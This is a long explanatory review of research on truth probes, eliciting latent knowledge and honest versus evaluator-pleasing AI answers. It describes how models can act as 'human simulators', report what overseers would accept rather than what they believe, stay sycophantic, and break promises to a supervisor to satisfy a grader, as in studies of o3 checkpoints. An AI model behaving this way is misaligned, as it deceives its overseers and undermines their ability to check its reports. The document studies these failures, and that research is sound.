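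Mathematics is also unusual because a rule generates the right answers. No rule determines where a particular person was born, so the true answer may be as hard to predict as a random error and could lose its advantage. Researchers could test this with a corpus like the one in *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026), which includes contradictory biographies of 1,000 fictional people. They would need to keep the list of possible birthplaces short. When Krestnikov calculated the share for Wikipedia names with about 2,800 alternatives each, the correct name's share was only 5.6%, even for a model trained on error-free text.

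The result for consistent errors depends less on the size of the model, so it is more likely to hold for models of other sizes. If two systems of answers are equally common, simple and consistent with the rest of the corpus, training a model to predict text does not favour the true one.

In real text, though, false systems are rarely consistent with everything else. Someone who believes the Earth is flat has to explain flight times and eclipses, and a large model's training data covers both. In a preliminary experiment, Krestnikov added steps that checked the false rule's results against other mathematics. Pair accuracy rose from 47% to 71% in the smallest model and from 51% to 61% in the largest. He didn't calculate the corrected share here, so the improvement could be another artefact of pair accuracy.

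## Beliefs of past eras: is "true" stored apart from "people say so"?

Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through the luminiferous ether, an invisible substance filling all of space. This was a consistent false system, like the ones that small models learned as readily as correct mathematics. But in real text, later writers also explain that there is no ether and why people once believed in it. A model could learn both facts and store them separately. Researchers test whether models do this with truth probes, which they train to tell true statements from false ones using a model's activations.

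### How to train a truth probe

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, worked with Meta's LLaMA-2 models. Their simplest method has four steps:

1. Write short statements from a template, some true ("The city of Tokyo is in Japan") and some false ("The city of Chicago is in Canada").
2. Run each statement through the model and save the activations at the final full stop.
3. Average the activations for the true statements and subtract the average for the false ones. The result is the "truth direction".
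4. Score new statements, preferably about something else, by how far their activations lie along this direction.

Marks and Tegmark chose to probe activations at the full stop based on an experiment with pairs of statements. They ran the model on a true statement about Toronto, then copied the activations, one position at a time, into a run on a false statement about Chicago. Activations at the end of the statement were among those that did most to make the model answer "TRUE". They could also edit activations to make the model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This shows that the model uses the information the probe reads, but not what that information represents.

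### Likely, familiar or true

True statements are usually also likely text. The correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability LLaMA-2-70B gave it was 0.85 in the dataset about cities and 0.95 in one about Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark reversed this correlation by adding "not". For example, the model's most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. The correlations for negated statements were −0.63 and −0.89, so a probe that has to handle both kinds of statement can't rely on probability. Wording isn't an easy shortcut either, since Garg found that it alone predicts truth little better than guessing on most of these datasets.

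Word associations are harder to exclude, because "Paris" and "France" go together even with a "not" between them. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on plain statements about cities at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4, the probes separated true from false almost perfectly on new plain statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they ranked nearly all the false ones above the true ones. A probe that detected only whether the city and country belong together would do the same. This reversal disappeared in the middle layers, so a researcher who probes only an early layer could mistake an association for truth.

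Poulis and colleagues conclude that truth directions are reliable mainly when the model only has to recall facts. When a statement required the model to do arithmetic, or to count how many of five cities were in Germany, probes could read truth only in later layers. Probes also transferred less well as the number of steps grew. Asking the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the direction, and could improve transfer to simple factual tasks. The four models they tested had at most 9 billion parameters, and larger ones may do better. Marks and Tegmark found that true and false statements separated in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" in a 13-billion-parameter model, but in the same direction in a 70-billion-parameter one.

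A truth probe might also detect coherence, or whether a statement fits with others. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer transformer on a corpus where true statements appeared with other true statements and false ones with false ones. The network could predict the next words better if it recognised which kind of text it had been given. It first memorised individual facts, and much later separated true statements from false ones along a direction in its activations. The paper also reports supporting evidence from ordinary language models.

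This is a plausible origin for truth directions, but it explains why a model would separate two kinds of text, not why it would work out which kind is right. If false statements are also consistent with each other, the researcher's labels determine which kind the probe classifies as "true", as with the imaginary writers and their made-up operations.

Almost every statement that a researcher confidently labels as true is also presented as true in most reference works. A probe for truth and a probe for common opinion would therefore have nearly identical training data, and telling them apart requires statements on which truth and common opinion differ.

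### Darwin and the ether

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) looks for such statements among the beliefs of past eras. It uses ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Herodotus, and five generic characters, such as a Renaissance advisor. For each one, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 120 "era-believed" statements, which are false today but would probably have been accepted by the character. One for Darwin is that the luminiferous ether transmits light waves. The model also wrote 120 "era-false" statements, which are false today and which the character would have rejected too.

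These statements are all false, so a probe that tracks only truth should give both kinds low scores. The probe did this in Llama 3.3 70B, the study's main model. The average score was −1.10 for era-believed statements and −0.97 for era-false ones, compared with +0.41 for statements that were accepted then and are still true. The era-believed statements scored slightly lower than the era-false ones, which is good evidence that the probe doesn't just track whether people once believed something.

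Sturgeon and colleagues then trained a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements, and it was right 95.2% of the time. Its direction was almost unrelated to the truth direction. The cosine similarity between the two was −0.003, compared with the roughly 0.023 they would expect for two random directions. They conclude that what a character would endorse and what is true are different properties inside the model.

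### What the second probe may have found

The high accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks, because a language model wrote the two sets of statements from different instructions. For the era-believed set, Sturgeon and colleagues asked for superseded theories, outdated medical beliefs and social assumptions. For the era-false set, they asked for statements such as invented historical events and errors about subjects the character knew well. They describe the sets as matched by topic, but a probe might do well just by distinguishing old theories from made-up history, which requires no information about who believed what.

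A baseline using static word vectors would help to check this, and they don't report one, or any other baseline that uses only the text. Such vectors did surprisingly well at recognising pain and emotion. Garg turns the comparison with such a baseline into a single number:

share of headroom = (probe score − baseline score) / (best possible score − baseline score)

If the best possible score is 100%, the same 95.2% could mean very different things:

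| Accuracy of word vectors | Share of headroom reached by the probe |
|---|---|
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 52% |
| 95% | 4% |

Sturgeon and colleagues have released their statements, so anyone could run this comparison.

The near-zero cosine between the two probes doesn't show which property the second one detects either. All the statements in its training data have the same truth value, so truth can't help it separate them. A probe that detected whether a sentence mentions a date would probably also be nearly perpendicular to the truth direction. The result is evidence that the two probes detect different things, but the second might detect subject matter instead of popularity.

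The study's other limitation, which a better baseline wouldn't fix, is that it uses modern consensus to decide which statements are false. Physicists no longer believe in the ether, for example, and today's textbooks say so. A probe that tracked current expert opinion would classify both kinds of statement as false, just as a probe that tracked the truth would. The experiment can therefore separate truth from what people used to say, but not from what people say now.

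### When a model plays a character

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether making a model speak as Darwin changes what the truth probe reads. They used four methods:

- A prompt that describes the character.
- Up to 32 questions and answers containing biographical facts, without the character's name.
- Fine-tuning on 300 answers in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer process that trains the model on a written description of the character's worldview and then on self-descriptions in character.

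For comparison, they included models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful answer, here bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects.

They scaled the truth scores so that the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. They also tested the model's behaviour in two ways after writing a false claim into its previous answer. In one test, they replied that many experts disagree and checked whether the model defended the claim. In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

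| | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After fine-tuning, the model played the character, giving the character's identity as its own 98.4% of the time. But its truth score for the character's false beliefs hardly moved, and it usually gave them up when challenged. When challenged on claims that are actually true, it defended them 64.9% of the time. A model can evidently say that the ether exists while its activations for that claim are still mostly like those for false claims. This is stronger evidence than the 95.2% result because the statements are the same before and after training, so their wording can't explain the result.

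The three rises in the table are not fully comparable. The figure for emergent misalignment comes from different statements, mainly denials of atrocities and praise for the people responsible. The figure for Open Character Training is the rise in era-believed statements minus the rise in era-false ones, and it comes from a different layer. Sturgeon and colleagues made a fairer comparison between ordinary character training and emergent misalignment, using the same settings and about 7,000 examples for both. The rise was +0.17 for character training and +0.44 for emergent misalignment, although the statements still differed.

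Emergent misalignment also rotated the truth direction: the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Retraining the probe didn't create the effect, since the rise for atrocity denial was even larger with the original probe (+0.48) than with the retrained one (+0.29).

Behaviour is an imperfect check on these probe readings. The misaligned models also defended false claims about harmless subjects, even though the truth scores for those claims had barely changed. Sturgeon and colleagues attribute this to a general reluctance to back down. For the fine-tuned characters, truth scores correlated only weakly (0.21) with whether the model defended a claim. It defended about 7% of claims with low scores and 27% of those with high scores.

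### The protection gap

Another result from the same study seems to contradict the finding that role-play barely changes the truth score. The "protection gap" is

gap = change in score for era-believed statements − change for era-false statements

On the probe's raw scale, the gap was +0.93 for fine-tuning, +0.86 for the prompt, +0.56 for Open Character Training and +0.46 for the biographical facts. Most of the gap comes from other statements' scores falling, so the shift towards the character's beliefs is smaller than these figures suggest. In one breakdown of the fine-tuned models, era-false statements fell by 1.67 and era-believed ones by only 0.07. Simple facts that are true in every era fell by 2.55, so the fall can't have been a response to falsehood.

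On a scale set by true and false statements about the era, the gap for fine-tuning was only +0.08. Rescaling alone probably can't explain such a large drop, since the average scores for the true and false statements differed by only 1.38 on the raw scale in another of the paper's analyses. The calculations may also have differed in whether the model received the character's prompt.

Another problem is that the breakdown comes from layer 30, where the probe did not work on statements in a chat format. Sturgeon and colleagues had trained it on plain text and then applied it to chat-format statements. At layers 24 to 30 of Llama, it ranked true statements above false ones no better than chance, although at layer 56 it still did so with an AUC of 0.92.

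At that layer, biographical facts about the right character produced a gap of +0.88. In the controls, facts about other characters produced a gap of +0.67, and neutral facts about things like Antarctica produced about +0.35. Most of the effect in Llama therefore didn't depend on playing the right character. In the smaller Qwen 3 8B, only facts about the right character produced a positive gap. Together, these results suggest that role-play slightly changes how the probe ranks falsehoods, without making the model treat the character's beliefs as true.

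### Models that never saw the later text

A model playing Darwin still has everything it learned from modern physics textbooks. Researchers can avoid this by training a new model only on old text. If a truth probe on such a model rated "the ether exists" as true, this would suggest that the truth direction follows the consensus of the training text. Published tests of these models have so far focused on historical events and general ability, but they also show how hard it is to keep later knowledge out.

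In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913, nearly all of it from books in Harvard's library. They removed library stamps, web addresses and modern publishing details. When they trained the model to follow instructions, they limited the example answers to words from an old source passage and a short list of words like "the" and "this".

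In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens of text from before 1931, using a classifier to filter out documents with anachronistic phrases. They also trained a "modern twin" with the same design on recent web text, so that researchers can compare the effects of the two corpora. Their later training was less strict about keeping out modern influence, since it used modern Claude models to judge talkie's answers and hold conversations with it. An earlier version spoke in lists after this training.

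Luo and colleagues tested both models on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They measured each model's surprisal per byte on a description of each event and its year. Surprisal began to rise around each model's cutoff, but stayed roughly flat for a modern Llama model. They then asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. In the next table, the higher figure in each range counts answers that gave some correct further information, and the lower figure counts only those that also gave the right year.

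| | Text up to | Recalled events before the cutoff | Recalled events after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2–20.3% | 0.1–0.6% |
| talkie | 1930 | 34.5–53.3% | 0.0–0.9% |

The low figures for later events are encouraging, but TypewriterLM's figures are low partly because it can explain so few of the events its training data was meant to cover. It would also fail to recall most of the events that leaked into that data. Luo and colleagues traced two of its leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running series that the library had dated by their first year. Levine and colleagues found that talkie had learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany.

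Surprise has its own weakness as a test, which Liu (2026) found in *Lüshi-1840* with a model of classical Chinese whose training text was meant to stop at 1840. Liu first dated books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines, which assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After Liu redated the books, the model's surprise relative to a modern model was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820. For modern general-purpose models, the ratio was about 1.00.

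But the rise began before 1840, because the court chronicles that dominate the later part of the corpus end in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the corpus of a smaller model, the ratio fell from 1.33 to 1.16. The test therefore measures how well the corpus covers each period's records, which depends on reporting as well as time. It also missed contamination that Liu knew about, including 2,741 notes by a 1924 editor in one medical book.

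A small leak of modern text into the training data could matter a lot for the ether, because a model might learn from one modern preface that physicists abandoned the theory, even if it recalled almost no events from after 1913.

### "Mary believes it" and "it is true"

Researchers can also state a belief in the prompt and test whether a model confuses it with the facts. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) does this with a benchmark called KaBLE, which has 13 tasks based on 1,000 statements, half of them true and half false. In one task, a user says "I believe that" followed by a statement, then asks whether they believe it. Another task asks the same about someone else's belief, such as Mary's. The correct answer is always yes, even if the statement is false. The models were right 80.7% of the time about other people's beliefs but only 54.4% of the time about the user's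 own.

The 2025 version of the study covered 24 models. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief than a true one. For a third person's beliefs, like Mary's, the reduction was only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models. The newer models can therefore report a third person's belief almost as reliably when it is false as when it is true.

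That success is easy to overrate, since the prompt states the belief and the model only has to repeat it. A program that always answered yes would get every question in these tasks right. The errors are more informative because they show that whether a statement is true interferes with the model's answers about who believes it.

*Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (Nguyen and Salim, 2026) tested ten open models with 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", the models were 28 percentage points more accurate when the claim was true than when it was false. The gap grew to 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt" the models were 14 points less accurate when the claim was true.

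They attribute the errors to models checking whether the claim is true instead of answering the question. This would also explain the reversal for "seriously doubt", because a model that finds the claim false will tend to agree that the user doubts it. In a sample of the models' written reasoning, the answer was correct 25.1% of the time when the model checked a false claim and 75.8% of the time otherwise.

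Nguyen and Salim tested this explanation by adding an instruction that either required or forbade fact-checking. The table shows accuracy on false claims:

| Expression | No instruction | Fact-checking required | Fact-checking forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe, think, suppose, am certain (average) | 48.3% | 37.2% | 80.7% |
| Vaguely remember | 33.4% | 25.0% | 62.0% |
| Am 80% confident | 57.0% | 36.0% | 81.5% |
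| Seriously doubt | 69.1% | 61.2% | 80.6% |

So the models can usually distinguish a belief from the facts when the instruction makes clear which one the user wants. The remaining errors may have other causes, and the study didn't include the leading commercial models.

Nguyen and Salim also tried to reduce fact-checking by weakening the model's internal attention to the claim while it answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on false beliefs rose from 59% to 71%, while its accuracy at judging whether the same kind of claim was true fell only from 83% to 80%. The other nine models showed small, mixed or no effects.

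## Questions the overseer cannot check: honest answers and answers people would accept

Researchers could grade the models' answers about Mary's beliefs because they had written those beliefs into the prompt. Overseers often don't know the right answer. If a model reviews a million lines of code and reports no security flaws, the people relying on it may be unable to check. It may also have learned in training to give answers that people accept, and these match the true answers only to the extent that people can judge what is true.

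### The diamond and the camera

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, takes the video so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then searches for actions that lead to a video the owner will like, such as one with the diamond still on its pedestal.

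Some of these actions keep thieves out. Others might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the actions can be too complicated for the owner to tell which kind they are. But the predictor could hardly predict what a tampered camera will show unless its activations reflected the tampering. Christiano and colleagues call this information latent knowledge and ask how to train the system to report it.

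They reasonably assume that the predictor has this knowledge, but they could be wrong. Researchers found no accurate street map inside the taxi model trained on shortest paths, even though its routes were nearly perfect.

The obvious approach is to add a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's activations. The owner trains it on simple cases, in which anyone watching can tell what happened, and hopes it will also answer correctly in complicated cases. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. An honest reporter translates the predictor's representation of the room into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person watching the predicted video would conclude. Here is how each would answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

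| What happens | What the camera shows | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A skilled thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training data contain only cases like the first two, so both reporters get perfect scores. If the people labelling the data make mistakes that a model can predict, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces them.

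### Why harder training cases may not help

Christiano and colleagues looked for training data that would favour the honest reporter. In one proposal, a person operates the vault, tries to fool other people, and then labels what really happened. Suppose the camera's software has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of, and the operator uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 will miss the trick, so a reporter that copies this observer will give the wrong answer and score worse in training.

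But another reporter could simulate an ideal observer who checks all 100. It would do as well in training as the honest reporter, and would still fail if the AI system used a weakness that no person could think of. Their other proposals ran into similar problems:

| Proposal | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| Use AI assistants to teach people more about the world, so that they can label harder cases | The reporter simulates a better-informed person, who still knows less than the predictor |
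| Search for the change in people's picture of the world that most improves their predictions | The best picture might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, so people couldn't use it to label the data |
| Reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the honest reporter can give different answers for identical videos | The reporter picks at random among the situations that would fit the video |

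The last proposal comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a page by the group that published the original work. ("ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge.)

These counterexamples show that a training method could fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues reject a method as soon as they can describe one plausible case in which it fails, because they want methods that keep working however capable models become. The group wrote in the Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such cases "may or may not come up in practice".

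### The weather reporter

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalized the argument as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their main example, developers train a model to answer questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. They also want it to answer questions about sunshine, which the reports don't measure.

Friedl and colleagues draw the situation as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what and which information the model can use:

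- Sunshine → the three measurements
- The measurements and the question → the model's answer
- The measurements, the question and the answer → the reward

No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers can't reward an answer for matching something they can't observe.

A quantity is observable for someone who has direct access to it when making a decision, and latent otherwise. Astronomers inferred Neptune's position from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus, so the planet was latent for them. It became observable for Johann Galle when he saw it through a telescope in 1846. In the weather example, sunshine is latent for both the model and the developers, but the model may be better at inferring it from the measurements.

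An answer is truthful if it is correct. It is honest if the model's own beliefs make no other answer more probable. In symbols, answering y to a question about Y is honest if, for every other possible value z,

P_model(Y = y | observations) ≥ P_model(Y = z | observations)

A football referee who relies on a linesman who is right 99% of the time will sometimes make a call that is honest but false. Friedl and colleagues prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable model whose observations determine the answer. So if developers can check such a model's answers, rewarding true answers also rewards honesty.

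To cover the other cases, they add an evaluator, a person or program that forms its own best guess and gives a reward of 1 to answers that match it. They first prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally will be dishonest, because giving the evaluator's answer earns more reward. Random mistakes need not have this effect, since the truth may still be the best prediction of the evaluator's answer. Similarly, the models trained on contradictory mathematics favoured correct answers only when the errors were random.

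The impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training at all. It has three conditions:

1. The evaluator is right in every training situation.
2. The evaluator is wrong in at least one situation outside training.
3. As far as the developers know, the training method could produce any model that performs optimally in training.

Under these conditions, training may produce a human simulator. (Friedl and colleagues call it an "evaluation simulator" because the evaluator may be a program.)

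Suppose the evaluator assumes that every mild, dry day is sunny, while the model has learned from older records that such days are usually foggy if there is no wind. All the training reports come from breezy places:

| | Mild, dry and breezy (in training) | Mild, dry and windless (not in training) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual weather | Sunny | Foggy |
| Evaluator's guess | Sunny | Sunny |
| Honest model | Sunny | Foggy |
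| Human simulator | Sunny | Sunny |

The proof compares two goals, giving the true answer and giving the evaluator's answer. In training, the evaluator is always right, so the same answers are best for both goals, and a model that pursues the second goal everywhere performs optimally. By the third condition, the training method could produce this model, however many breezy days are added to the training data. On a windless day, the model will answer "sunny" although its own beliefs favour fog.

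### What the theorem leaves open

The third condition matters most. In practice, training methods favour some models over others that score equally well, and they might favour honest ones. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, cite evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple functions first. They also cite experiments in which Collin Burns and co-workers trained strong models on a weaker model's flawed labels. The strong models avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors.

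A human simulator has to model people's reasoning as well as the situation, so an honest reporter might be the simpler of the two. But if the predictor represents the world in a way that is hard to translate into human terms, the human simulator might be simpler. Nobody knows which case is more common, and the theorem gives no probability for either.

It also covers only feedback that depends on the model's behaviour. Developers might be able to distinguish the two kinds of model by their activations, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. Developers can also improve the evaluator, for example by installing a sunshine sensor, although there will probably always be some questions it cannot check.

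Friedl and colleagues make other assumptions that simplify real training. They assume that the model and the developers divide the world into the same variables, which excludes the case where the model has nothing that corresponds to "diamond". Their result about predictable mistakes also applies to models that choose the best possible answer under any change in circumstances, which real models don't do. The result is better read as a statement about what training rewards than as a claim that every model whose judges make predictable mistakes is dishonest.

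### Alice and Bob

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, examined the internals of models that they had trained to give wrong answers on cue. They fine-tuned each of eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, separately on 12 sets of questions with two possible answers, which made 96 "quirky" models. The models learned to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a plausible but false rule when "Bob" appeared. On addition problems, for example, Bob accepts a result only if its first digit is one too high, so he would call 23 + 45 = 78 true and 23 + 45 = 68 false, and Alice would say the opposite.

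In the main test, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on the easiest quarter of the questions, using only prompts with Alice's name. They then applied the probes to the hardest quarter, with Bob's name in the prompt. This imitates an overseer who can check easy answers from a model that behaves well and wants to know the truth about hard ones when it doesn't. They measured success as

share of gap recovered = (probe's AUC − Bob's AUC) / (Alice's AUC − Bob's AUC)

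Probes trained to predict Bob's answers had an average AUC of 0.53, and probes trained to predict Alice's had an average of 0.87. The best method recovered 75% of the gap, or an AUC of roughly 0.79. It recovered 89% when the questions were no harder than those used for training.

On the nine sets of questions where Alice's and Bob's scores were far enough apart for a stable comparison, the best method recovered between 40% and 92%. Methods that need no answer key, which look for a direction along which a statement and its negation get opposite values, did worse. They recovered 54% when trained on Alice's easy questions, but only 15% and 36% when trained on all the prompts together, as their inventors intended.

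Detecting that a model is behaving unusually may be easier than detecting that it is lying. Mallen and colleagues recorded the usual pattern of probe scores across layers for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far new cases departed from it. This separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones with an AUC of 0.95, without any examples of Bob's behaviour. However, the method can only flag a case as unusual and can't identify the right answer.

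The experiment is good evidence that a model can output one answer while its activations still contain another, and that a simple probe can find the second. It is weaker evidence about human simulators. Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the correct answers under Alice's name, so the probe might be detecting what Alice would say. Because Alice is always right in this experiment, the results can't distinguish that from the truth. The owner of the vault also has nobody like Alice who can supply correct answers about perfect fakes.

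### How much the activations add

A probe helps an overseer only if it reveals something that the model's output doesn't. The probe in *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) appears to reveal a lot more. Armstrong and colleagues averaged the difference between a model's activations for right and wrong answers to 50 questions. This gave them a direction, and on new questions they chose the answer whose activations lay furthest along it. They tested five models with one to eight billion parameters. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, this method was right 72–81% of the time, compared with 29–40% for choosing the answer with the highest probability.

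The comparison favours the probe because the probe learned from 50 labelled examples from the same test, while the model's output was scored only by the probability of the answer's words, which is high for popular phrases. A direction learned from school science questions also failed to transfer to TruthfulQA. This seriously limits its use to an overseer, who needs a probe trained on uncontroversial facts to keep working where truth and popular opinion differ.

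Recent comparisons with better baselines found much smaller benefits. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) first predicts a model's errors from its output, then adds its activations:

| | Increase in AUC, Qwen | Increase in AUC, Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Whether an identifier exists in a database | 0.0016 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.0289 | 0.0596 |

The activations added information in all four cases, but very little in the first task, even though activations alone had worked better on that task than on the multiple-choice questions. For Qwen, a predictor that received only the identifier already had an AUC of 0.98, so we learn almost nothing new from an excellent probe score there.

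*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that ten features of the visible answer predicted errors at least as well as probes when models wrote their answers normally. It also describes a task designed so that the wording of an answer doesn't show whether it is right. An ant follows a list of moves on a grid, and the model sees a claim about where it ends up. For short paths, a score taken from the model's output reached 0.59 and a probe reached 0.70, where guessing scores 0.5. For paths too long for the model to follow, the figures were 0.54 and 0.58.

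Activations sometimes contain information that the output doesn't, but most of what a probe detects may be available to anyone who reads the answer carefully. This doesn't rule out human simulators, because the tests used ordinary questions with known answers, where training gives little reward for withholding information. They can't show how large the gap between activations and output would be if training had rewarded a false answer.

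### Descriptions of another model's thoughts

Some tools produce a description in words instead of a score. A language model called a verbalizer takes activations from a second model, the target, and describes what they represent. An overseer could ask the verbalizer whether the target's activations reflect tampering with the camera.

But the verbalizer has its own knowledge of the world. If the activations show that the target has just processed text about a woman born in the United States, the verbalizer can add plausible details that the target never represented. Researchers who examined such tools in 2025 found evidence of such unfaithful descriptions in two tasks, extracting features of a text and recalling facts. A description may be true, and may even match what most models would represent, without being evidence of what the target represents.

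Checking a verbalizer brings back the overseer's original problem. People compare its descriptions with what they expect the target to represent, so they reward descriptions that seem reasonable. A verbalizer that reads the target's knowledge and one that guesses it from the topic will score the same when the target represents what people expect. The two differ when the target represents something surprising, which is when an overseer most needs the tool.

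Similar doubts apply when a model describes itself. In one kind of test, models learn to predict labels researchers calculated from the models' own activations. Classifiers that received only the input text did equally well, so success on this test does not by itself show self-knowledge. An overseer should therefore give any such tool's input to a model without access to the activations and see whether that model produces the same description.

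### Describing a better judge

Harris and colleagues try to avoid training a human simulator without looking inside the model. Their method, Evaluation-Conditioned Training, adds a description of the evaluator to each training prompt. They hope the model learns to adapt its answers to the evaluator described. If it does, users can describe a better evaluator than any that took part in training.

They tested this with one-digit sums. A user gives an answer, and the model must reply that it is correct or incorrect. The prompt also states how suggestible the evaluator is, as a percentage. For a wrong answer from the user, the rewards were:

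- 1 for correcting the user
- s for agreeing with the user

In training, s varied from 0.5 to 1.5, which the prompt described as a suggestibility of 33% to 100%. Harris and colleagues then tested the model with a suggestibility of 0%, which was outside the training range.

| | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without descriptions | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled descriptions | 47.6% | 48.4% |
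| Trained with correct descriptions | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The false agreement rates are probably percentages of all answers, since they and the accuracy add up to nearly 100%. If so, the first two models agreed with almost every wrong sum, because about half of the sums were right. The third model's average covers nine training runs. Six learned to use the description, and the other three stayed sycophantic, meaning they kept telling users what they wanted to hear.

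The test is easier than the vault, whose owner has no training cases in which somebody detects a perfect fake. In the test, correcting the user earned more reward than agreeing whenever s was below 1, which was true in half of the training prompts. The model therefore saw many cases in which honesty earned more reward, along with a label that identified them, and only had to extend the pattern from 33% to 0%.

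In a second experiment, Harris and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on politically slanted answers, each labelled with its slant. When they asked the model for an unbiased perspective, its answers were even-handed 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a model trained without labels. The original model scored 82.0% before any slanted training, so the labels prevented only part of the decline.

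Harris and colleagues acknowledge that a model might ignore the description of an evaluator it finds implausible. It might also give the answer people would expect a perfect evaluator to approve. That answer would be honest only if people's expectations were right.

### Siding with the grader

Reinforcement learning rewards a model for outputs that a grader, usually a program, scores highly. A model could earn these rewards by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader scores highly, and the two look the same whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separate these cases by changing what the model believes about the grader.

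They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents reverse the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but couldn't finish the task without it. If a model does what the grader rewards, the first copy should break its promise more often.

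Højmark and colleagues ran this on two checkpoints, saved copies of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training:

| Share of promises broken | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Before it trained on the documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time. So the documents' main effect was to make it honest when they described a grader that rewards honesty. An overseer who saw only the 9% figure would have trusted the late checkpoint more than the early one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar pattern.

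They also tested harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code, so that they could compare several authorities. For each of four checkpoints, they trained 36 copies and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The tendency to follow the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law grew during training. Results changed little when the grader wasn't one of the two parties, so better memory of the documents in general probably doesn't explain the increase. The increase was clear on some tasks, but results were mixed on others.

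To validate the method, Højmark and colleagues built three models, each designed to please a known authority. The method identified the right authority in nearly every comparison, but the model built to please users appeared to favor the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to incomplete training of that model. The result is still a reason to trust the change in score between checkpoints more than the score of any single checkpoint.

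This is the best evidence here that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward. But the conflict was over what to do rather than what is true, so a model that breaks a promise to please a grader might still give an honest answer about where the diamond is. The checkpoints also had no safety training, so the percentages may not apply to the o3 model that OpenAI released.

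### Where overseers are likely to go wrong

An easy mistake is to test a model on questions with known answers and then trust it equally on questions without them. An honest reporter and a human simulator give the same answers to the test questions, so they get the same score however many questions the test contains. This is true whether human simulators are common or rare.

Overseers are also likely to reward their own consistent errors. Before Harris and colleagues trained it, the model in the experiment with sums agreed with wrong answers about as often as the model they trained without descriptions did. Adding judges won't correct a misconception they all share, just as ten websites can copy one wrong date. Good behaviour in a test with an obvious grader is weak evidence about behaviour elsewhere, at least for models like the late o3 checkpoint.

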